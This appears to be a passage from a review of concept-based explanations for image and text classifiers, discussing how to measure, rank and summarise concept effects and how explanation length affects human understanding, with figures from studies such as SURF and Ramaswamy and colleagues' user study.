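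Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, found an even bigger gap. They extracted ten concepts from a BERT classifier of film reviews and set them to zero one at a time. The ConceptSHAP concepts recovered 95.8% of the classifier's predictions, but removing one of them changed this figure by only 0.06 percentage points on average. Concepts from their own method recovered 94.5%, and removing one changed the figure by 9.5 points. The comparison favours their method because they trained it to make such changes large. A small change also doesn't prove that a concept is irrelevant, since several concepts may carry the same information, like the stripes and hooves of the zebra classifier.

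Both methods rebuild the activations from the concepts, so they explain a copy of the classifier. Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error, which is the typical gap between the original score and the sum of the concepts' contributions. This error is at most the gap between the original score and the copy's score, plus the gap between the copy's score and that sum. If these gaps are 0.05 and 0.02, the error is at most 0.07. The second gap disappears if every step from the concepts to the score is linear.

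### Averaging over photos

Suppose that 4% of the holiday photos show an umbrella, half of them on beaches and half in city streets. Removing the umbrella lowers the average "summer" score from 0.9 to 0.5 on beaches, but raises it from 0.1 to 0.5 in streets. The umbrella therefore raises the average score by 0.4 on beaches and lowers it by 0.4 in streets, so its average effect across all these photos is 0. With 400 such photos, the standard error of this average is 0.02. A report of "0.00, plus or minus 0.04" would look like good evidence that umbrellas don't matter.

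The odd-number classifier is an extreme case. Adding or removing any concept changes the output for every input, but the output rises as often as it falls, so every concept has an average effect of 0.

The simplest remedy is to report the spread of the individual effects, which for umbrellas has a standard deviation of 0.4. This spread is easily confused with variation between runs. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) reports standard deviations for the average effects of concepts on restaurant review ratings, but these measure how much the averages vary across ten runs with different random seeds. A concept could have a tiny standard deviation across runs and still affect individual reviews in opposite ways.

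The spread of the effects is harder to estimate than their average, because it requires both versions of each photo, and errors in the altered photos inflate the estimate. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of 0.3, the measured standard deviation will be 0.5. With the same errors, even a concept that had the same effect on every photo would show a standard deviation of 0.3.

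Reporting effects for subgroups is more informative, but the analyst has to think of separating beaches from streets. She could also search for subgroups by checking whether each concept's effect depends on whether each other concept is present. With 20 concepts, that means 380 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about 19 of them would look significant by chance even if no effect varied. She should therefore search for subgroups in half of the photos and use the other half to confirm what she finds.

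She can also report effects within a class, as Goyal and colleagues do by giving their image generator the class label. For the holiday photos, the label would be the season when the photo was taken. Grouping the photos by the season that the classifier *predicts* would be misleading. The umbrella photos predicted as "summer" are mostly beach photos, because the street photos got low "summer" scores. Umbrellas would therefore seem always to raise the score.

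### Large effects and common concepts

Suppose that ice cream raises the "summer" score by 0.60 in the 1% of photos that show it, and that green leaves raise it by 0.10 in the 80% that show them. Which concept matters more depends on the question:

| | Ice cream | Green leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Effect where present | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Share of photos | 1% | 80% |
| Amount added to the average score | 0.006 | 0.08 |
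| Variance added to the scores | 0.0036 | 0.0016 |

To explain why the average "summer" score is as high as it is, an analyst should multiply each effect by the concept's frequency. Green leaves then matter about 13 times as much as ice cream.

The size of the effect is the better guide to how much a concept can change a single prediction. It is also the better guide if the classifier will receive different photos after deployment. For example, if an ice-cream company used the classifier on photos, half of which showed ice cream, and the effect stayed the same, ice cream would add 0.30 to the average.

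The last row shows how much each concept contributes to the differences in scores between photos. If the concept's effect is constant and the concept is independent of the others, this contribution equals the squared effect times the share of photos with the concept times the share without it. Ice cream is ahead again because a concept that nearly every photo contains can't explain much of the difference between their scores.

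None of these figures shows what the classifier would predict if someone added ice cream to the other 99% of photos. A person trying to trick the classifier into predicting "summer" would want to know that. To measure it, the analyst has to add the concept to photos that lack it.

### Combining the classes

A classifier's probabilities for the four seasons add up to 1, so the changes in them add up to 0. Some researchers therefore ignore the signs of the changes to get a single number for all the classes. *CausaLM* (2020), which explains text classifiers, attributes its definition of the causal concept effect to Goyal and colleagues but sums the absolute changes over the classes. In its example, a text has probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes, and its altered version has 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

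If we swap the two texts, so that the concept now favours the third class instead of the first two, the effect is still 0.6. Unlike the signed definition, this number does not show whether a class depends on the concept's presence or its absence. It also counts every shift twice, because whatever one class gains another class loses, so only 0.3 of the probability has moved.

The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. *CausaLM* averages over texts first, so opposite effects still cancel and umbrellas would get 0. Zhao and colleagues take the absolute value for each text first, which would give umbrellas 0.4 for "summer" alone. However, this method can make random errors look like effects. Suppose a concept has no effect, but each measurement is wrong by 0.05, upward as often as downward. The average absolute change would be 0.05, even though the signed average would be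 close to 0.

Effects on ordered classes, such as star ratings, can be combined into one number without losing the sign. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* reports how much each concept raises or lowers the average rating. But if the prediction for a review changes from a certain three stars to an equal chance of one or five, the average stays the same. Seasons have no such order, so it is better to report the classes with the largest gain and the largest loss. For snow, these might be +0.25 for "winter" and −0.20 for "summer".

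### Ranking and cutting

Ranking reduces effects of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.02 to first, second and third place. The ranking can be order-faithful and still hide that the third concept barely matters. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the first two concepts could easily swap places in another sample of photos.

If the analyst ranks concepts by signed effect, snow comes last, and cutting the list to four concepts removes it. This method leaves out any concept whose absence supports "summer", even though Goyal and colleagues wanted explanations to cover both presence and absence. Ranking by absolute size keeps snow near the top, but the analyst has to print the sign next to each name.

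The cut can also remove small effects that matter together. Sixteen concepts that each add 0.03 could add 0.48 in a photo that contains all of them. The cut can remove both concepts in a pair that can replace each other, such as stripes and hooves.

### Testing what the short explanation reproduces

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test how much of a network's output we can recover from a short explanation. They argue that the test should use only the concepts and importance scores that the explanation shows a user. The completeness score doesn't meet this condition because it ignores the importance scores and relies on an extra network. That network had about a million learned parameters in their experiments, so a user could not follow the calculation from the concepts to the prediction.

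Their own measure is called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). It predicts the network's unbounded score for each class with a simple sum over the concepts:

predicted class score = Σ (importance of the concept for the class × strength of the concept in the image)

They convert these scores to probabilities and compare them with the network's. The error for an image is half the sum of the absolute differences over all classes, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (They also report the average error in the unbounded scores.)

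To check the measure, they used a ResNet-50 network that classifies photos of 101 kinds of object. They built a perfect explanation from the weights of its last layer, then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally the concept directions too. A good measure should report a growing error. The table compares SURF with the tests that two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, introduced for themselves:

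| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importance | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's test | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's test | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's test doesn't use the importance scores, so it can't detect that they are random. On ConceptSHAP's test, the random explanation did much better than the perfect one. The extra network may have been poorly trained, since the perfect explanation contains everything needed to reproduce the scores.

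SURF was guaranteed to succeed with the perfect explanation because its formula has the same form as the network's last layer. The table is therefore better evidence against the other two tests than for SURF. The middle column also shows a weakness, because with random importance scores the formula still picked the network's top class for 97.5% of the photos, yet the error was 0.862. Part of that error may come from scale, since multiplying all the scores by the wrong factor makes the probabilities too even or too extreme without changing their order.

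Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that find their own concepts, with five concepts per class:

| Method | SURF error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| Grobrügge and colleagues | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Vielhaben and colleagues | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

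A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns many possible concepts but describes each input with only a few of them. It also had the lowest error on two other networks (0.226 and 0.567). In a different task, its explanations of a network that estimates people's ages were off by 3.67 years on average.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. For the method of Vielhaben and colleagues, the test sets the part that no named concept covers to zero, so the error measures what the named concepts leave out.

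The conclusion seems too harsh for some of the other methods. ICE's importance scores in this test are TCAV scores, which are shares of images and were not meant as multipliers. Most of the methods also find each class's concepts using only images of that class, so Kumar and Ahuja expect them to do badly on images of other classes, but SURF counts the errors for all 101 classes. Someone who only wants to know what drives predictions of "summer" may therefore get a better explanation than the error suggests.

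Longer explanations were more faithful for only some methods. As the number of concepts grew, the error fell steadily and then levelled off for the methods of Vielhaben and colleagues and of Grobrügge and colleagues. Kumar and Ahuja propose choosing the number of concepts at which extra ones stop helping. Sparse autoencoders improved at first and then fluctuated, while the other four methods barely improved or got worse on at least one measure. Zhao and colleagues tried between 3 and 100 concepts and found that longer lists recovered predictions more accurately, but removing a concept usually changed the predictions most when there were about as many concepts as classes.

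SURF applies only to a network's last layer. It also tests whether an explanation reproduces the scores, not whether its concepts are named correctly, so a direction that represents farmland would pass just as easily if it were called "jacket".

### A summary in four lines

If our analyst ranks her concepts by the absolute size of their average effect and keeps the top three, her summary of the "summer" score is "ice cream, snow, green leaves". With one more line, she can keep the sign, size, spread and frequency of each effect. The averages below compare photos that show the concept with the same photos after its removal, and each range covers the middle 80% of those photos:

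- Green leaves raise the score by 0.10 on average (range 0.05 to 0.15) and appear in 80% of photos.
- Snow lowers the score by 0.20 on average (range 0.10 to 0.30) and appears in 5% of photos.
- Ice cream raises the score by 0.60 on average (range 0.45 to 0.75) and appears in 1% of photos.
- Umbrellas raise the score by 0.40 on beaches and lower it by 0.40 in streets, and appear in 4% of photos, half of them in each place.

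The line about snow describes only the snowy photos, most of which would have had low "summer" scores even without the snow. Adding snow to a photo that scores 0.9 could lower its score by far more than 0.20, so the absence of snow may matter more than a reader would conclude from this line.

Users also can't add up the effects in the summary to get their combined effect on a single photo. For a beach photo with green leaves, an umbrella and an ice cream, the three effects add up to 1.10, but a probability can't rise by more than 1. At least one of these concepts must have a smaller effect when the others are present, and the summary would need a fifth line to show which.

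## How long an explanation people can use

The four-line summary of the "summer" score names only four concepts, but it contains fifteen figures, and umbrellas have opposite effects in two places. Whether a reader finds such a summary short depends on how many concepts it has, what form each entry takes, and how many statements she has to keep apart.

### What makes an explanation long

Ramaswamy and colleagues explain the class "bedroom" with a weighted sum of 37 concepts. It starts with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky, and ends with −0.1 for a flower. To apply it to a photo, a person has to look for all 37 concepts and add up the weights of those the photo contains.

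In this formula, each object is either present or absent, which most people can judge by looking at the photo. Other explanations give each concept a probability, such as a 0.74 chance that the photo shows a bed, or an unbounded number computed from the network's activations. A reader can't tell from the photo whether 0.74 is right, and an unbounded number is hard to interpret without others to compare it with.

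An explanation can also contain more statements than concepts. With 32 concepts and four classes, it may need as many as 128 weights. A minimal set of concepts can be short but still hard to understand. For ships, Canizales and Gopinath found the set of positive "bay" and negative "countryside", which a reader can understand only by knowing what a negative concept is and that only erasing both concepts changes the prediction.

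### A test with 8, 16 and 32 concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk to recruit 125 people in the United States, most of whom knew little about machine learning. One group of 25 got explanations with 8 concepts, another 25 got 16 concepts, and 50 got 32. The other 25 got only ten example photos that the model assigns to a class.

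The test photos showed either homes and hotels or commercial places such as shops. Participants with concept explanations marked each listed concept as present or absent. The screen used their answers to calculate a score for each of four classes, and they chose the class they thought the model had predicted. Most people did this for ten photos, but those with 32 concepts did only five because the full set had proved too long and overwhelming.

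| Explanation | Median time per photo | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photos | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

When an explanation had more concepts, people took longer and missed more of them. They spent less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with 8 and 1.4 seconds with 32, so rushing may explain some of the misses. The share of classes they got right hardly changed, perhaps because missing one concept matters less when the list contains many others.

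For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the class with the highest score matched the model's prediction. The scores were calculated from people's marks, and people didn't choose the class themselves. The researchers used only photos for which this calculation gives the model's prediction if the marks match the dataset's labels, so the whole shortfall of about 35 points from 100% came from marks that differed from the labels. In ordinary use, people would also see photos for which the explanation gives the wrong class even when their marks match the labels.

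Explanations with 8 concepts did 4.8 points better than example photos, but individual results varied widely. If the published standard deviations (24 and 30 points) describe differences between participants, the 95% interval for this advantage runs from about −10 to +20 points. The study therefore doesn't establish that concepts helped more than examples, and the examples took less time.

### Where the limit of 32 comes from

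In the second part of the study, participants saw bar charts of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts gave the model's predicted class, and chose the explanation they preferred. Eight concepts were chosen by 28% of participants, 16 by 33%, 32 by 21% and 64 by 6%, which leaves 12% for 4 concepts. Some participants wanted the most correct explanation, while others preferred 16 concepts because longer lists were only slightly more correct.

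Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude from the recognition results and these preferences that 32 concepts is an upper bound, but the evidence for that number is weak. Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, and recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32. The preferences would also support a stricter limit, since 73% of participants chose 16 concepts or fewer, and participants had no option between 32 and 64.

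The preferences also depend on the bar charts. If correctness had kept rising steeply up to 64 concepts, more people might have wanted the longest list. The researchers acknowledge that developers debugging a model may accept longer explanations than other users.

Even if 32 concepts is only a rough guide, earlier methods use far more. NetDissect and Net2Vec, which label the units of a network, use 1,197 concepts. Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which splits a prediction into contributions from concepts, uses 660. A concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts and then uses them to predict the class, has 112 concepts for birds.

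These numbers are vocabulary sizes, though, and a reader may see only a small part of a vocabulary. NetDissect gives each unit one label, so someone who looks up a unit sees one concept, however many the program tested. The comparison is fairest for the concept bottleneck model, where all 112 concepts can contribute to a prediction.

The study also can't show how well people understand causal effects, because its explanations didn't report any. The researchers fitted the weights to object labels and model outputs, and such weights can change with the choice of photos. People can also predict an output from a concept that merely appears alongside the cause, as cars often appear alongside bicycles. The researchers never asked participants how the prediction would change if an object, such as a bed, were removed from the photo.

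A limit for causal summaries could be higher than 32, because readers of a table of average effects don't have to search photos for objects, which probably took up much of the participants' time. It could also be lower, because readers have to understand what each effect compares, which this study didn't test.

### Setting the length in advance

A designer can also fix the length of an explanation and then measure how much accuracy is left. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method that predicts each class score as a weighted sum of K concepts, where the user chooses K. Training starts with all the available concepts and gradually forces the weights of all but K of them to zero.

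The user also chooses how to code each concept (present or absent, a probability, or any number) and what the explanation should match. It can match all the network's class scores or only its predicted class. Training then minimises

λ₁ × (mismatch with the network's output) + λ₂ × (mismatch with the concept labels)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals. With present-or-absent coding, the explanation uses the dataset's own labels, so only the first part matters.

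The researchers tested UFO on a network that classifies scenes. They used 16 concepts to explain its choice between "indoor" and "outdoor", and 32 to explain its choice among 16 groups of scenes. The table gives the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the network's, so lower is better:

| Coding of the concepts | Indoor or outdoor: match all scores | Indoor or outdoor: match predicted class | 16 groups: match all scores | 16 groups: match predicted class |
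|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present or absent | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| Probability | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
| Any number | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as they become easier to understand. The columns for matching all scores partly support this, since unrestricted numbers gave the smallest distance in both columns. But for indoor and outdoor scenes, probabilities did worse than present-or-absent coding, although probabilities are supposed to be harder to understand.

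The other two columns don't follow the pattern either, probably because the distance is a poor measure for explanations trained to match only the predicted class. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same predicted class as scores of 20 and 10, but the two pairs are far apart. (The distances are presumably in unbounded scores, since two lists of probabilities can't be more than 1.41 apart.)

Unrestricted numbers may also work well partly because they contain information that their names don't cover. The researchers point out that a number learned from the network's activations can include other things, even unlabelled concepts. If the number called "wardrobe" also reflects carpets and soft lighting, it will help reproduce the "bedroom" score, but readers will overestimate how much the wardrobe contributes.

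Changing the settings produced almost completely different lists. With present-or-absent coding, the top three concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counted against it) and pillow when the explanation had to match all scores, but cap, buffet and saucepan when it had to match only the predicted class. Two settings typically shared only one or two of their ten most important concepts for a scene. Two lists within the same length limit can therefore give very different explanations of the same network.

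UFO doesn't show how much each extra concept improves faithfulness, because the researchers set the number of concepts, K, to 16 or 32 based on the earlier human study and didn't vary it systematically. They also decided in advance which kinds of coding are easier to understand, without testing this on readers.

### Extra lines and new concepts

Experiments with rules give more direct evidence about length. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) wrote rules such as "weekend and raining → sad" about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens. Because the aliens were imaginary, participants had to rely on the rules. They checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules and the facts about one alien. The researchers recruited 600 people and analysed the answers of the 452 who passed practice questions.

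Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, extended this to two more tasks. In simulation, people worked out the recommendation themselves. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right. This time 367 of the 900 people recruited remained in the analysis. The table shows how many seconds each addition cost in the two studies:

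| Addition | Narayanan and colleagues: food | Narayanan and colleagues: medicine | Lage and colleagues: food | Lage and colleagues: medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts added the most time in both studies. Most of the effects of extra terms and repetitions were not statistically significant. The time added by each extra line differs about threefold between the studies, so neither figure can be generalized. In the later study, extra lines had a significant effect in only one setting, which was food according to the text but medicine according to the p-values in the table.

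The rules could either name a new concept, for example by stating that an alien who is checking the news or coughing counts as "windy", or write out "checking the news or coughing" wherever it was needed. People took 8 to 15 seconds longer with the names, although both teams had expected names to save time.

This is a warning against shortening an explanation by inventing terms. It applies most to concepts that a program finds in a network's activations, because a reader has to learn from example patches what "concept 7" is. It applies less to "bicycle", because readers already know the word and don't have to learn an arbitrary definition, such as that a coughing alien is "windy".

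Explanation length had little effect on accuracy in either study. However, the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions. Less careful readers might make more errors with a longer explanation instead of taking more time.

The type of question affected accuracy more than length did. In Lage and colleagues' experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions. If people got 95% of the simulation questions right, they would get roughly 80% of the counterfactual ones right. Counterfactual questions also took 14 to 21 seconds longer. Causal explanations are meant to help people answer such questions, so people may need more help using them than simulation tests suggest.

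Short explanations also have drawbacks. Lage and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which more complete explanations helped people understand how the system worked. They also cite a study of clinical software in which overly detailed explanations made people rely too much on the software, and short ones made them trust it less.

### Predicting a model after reading about it

A reader who has understood an explanation should be able to predict what the model will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 people and several types of saliency map, using the design that *CRAFT* later adopted. People saw no maps for the photos they were tested on, so they had to find a general rule and couldn't get the answer from the explanation.

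For huskies and wolves, uninformative maps didn't help (people were right 61.4% of the time in the last session, compared with 62.9% without maps), so the benefit of maps such as Grad-CAM's came from what they showed. On a set of photos chosen so that the model had misclassified half, no type of map improved accuracy overall. Colin and colleagues also found that the usual measures of faithfulness didn't predict which maps would help. They point out that a complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it.

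Results for concepts are just as mixed. On the husky task, the concepts found by *CRAFT* helped people even without local maps, but in the zebra study by Schrouff and colleagues, global explanations alone didn't help. Colin and colleagues describe a study on artificial images with known biases in which neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped people identify the biases. Concepts may have helped on the husky task because the model relied on one surprising cue, the background, which a few concepts can convey. A model that uses many ordinary cues is harder to summarise.

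People who can predict a model's output may still not know when to trust it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people saw models that worked identically but differed in how many features they displayed and whether their workings were visible. People predicted a model's output more accurately when it displayed few features and its workings were visible. But they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them, and seeing its workings made them worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspect information overload. A short explanation could therefore help a doctor predict a model's output and still distract the doctor from an obvious error.

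Some researchers now use language models in place of human readers. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model receives a description of the task and, in some conditions, a global list of concepts with their importance. It is then given examples of the classifier's predictions and has to predict the classifier's output on new inputs. This method makes it easy to compare many explanations, but it is less suitable for deciding how long an explanation should be, because a language model may easily handle 500 concepts when a person struggles with 32.

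### Reading a list as causes

Bjøru and colleagues argue that making explanations causal can also make them shorter. They build on Miller (2019), who wrote about explanation in the social sciences and claimed that explanations between people are implicitly causal. If readers will take "snow lowers the 'summer' score" as a causal claim anyway, a causally correct explanation needs no instructions on how to read it.

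The same premise implies that readers will misunderstand a short list of correlations. For example, the "bedroom" formula gives sky a weight of +1.3. The weight may only reflect what else is in photos that show sky, but a reader would naturally conclude that the classifier counts a view of the sky as evidence of a bedroom. The list would need a warning, which would make it longer. Bjøru and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation misleads people if they misinterpret it.

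People plausibly read explanations as causal, since Lage and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people's own explanations typically appeal to causes. But people might still read a table of numbers more cautiously, especially if it is labelled "correlations".

The saving in length is also smaller than it may seem. A correlational list needs only a one-sentence warning, however many concepts it contains, and a causal list needs notes of its own. A reader can't tell from "Old: +0.52" whether people's hair was allowed to turn grey, or from "red: +0.5" whether the alternative was green or grey. She also needs to know which photos the average covers.

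None of these experiments directly tests whether readers mistake correlations for causes, or whether causal wording allows shorter explanations. The counterfactual questions about aliens come closest, but the rules there were correct by design, so readers were never wrong to take them literally.

A direct test could use the classifier that ignores cars. One group would read that photos with cars score 0.72 higher for "bicycle". A second would read the same figure with a warning that it is only a correlation, and a third would read that adding or removing a car has no effect. All three groups would then predict how the score changes when a car is edited out of a photo. If the warning stopped the second group from expecting a large fall, causal wording would shorten the explanation by only about one sentence. If that group still expected a large fall, the case for causal explanations would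 be much stronger, because adding a warning to a list of correlations wouldn't make it safe to use.
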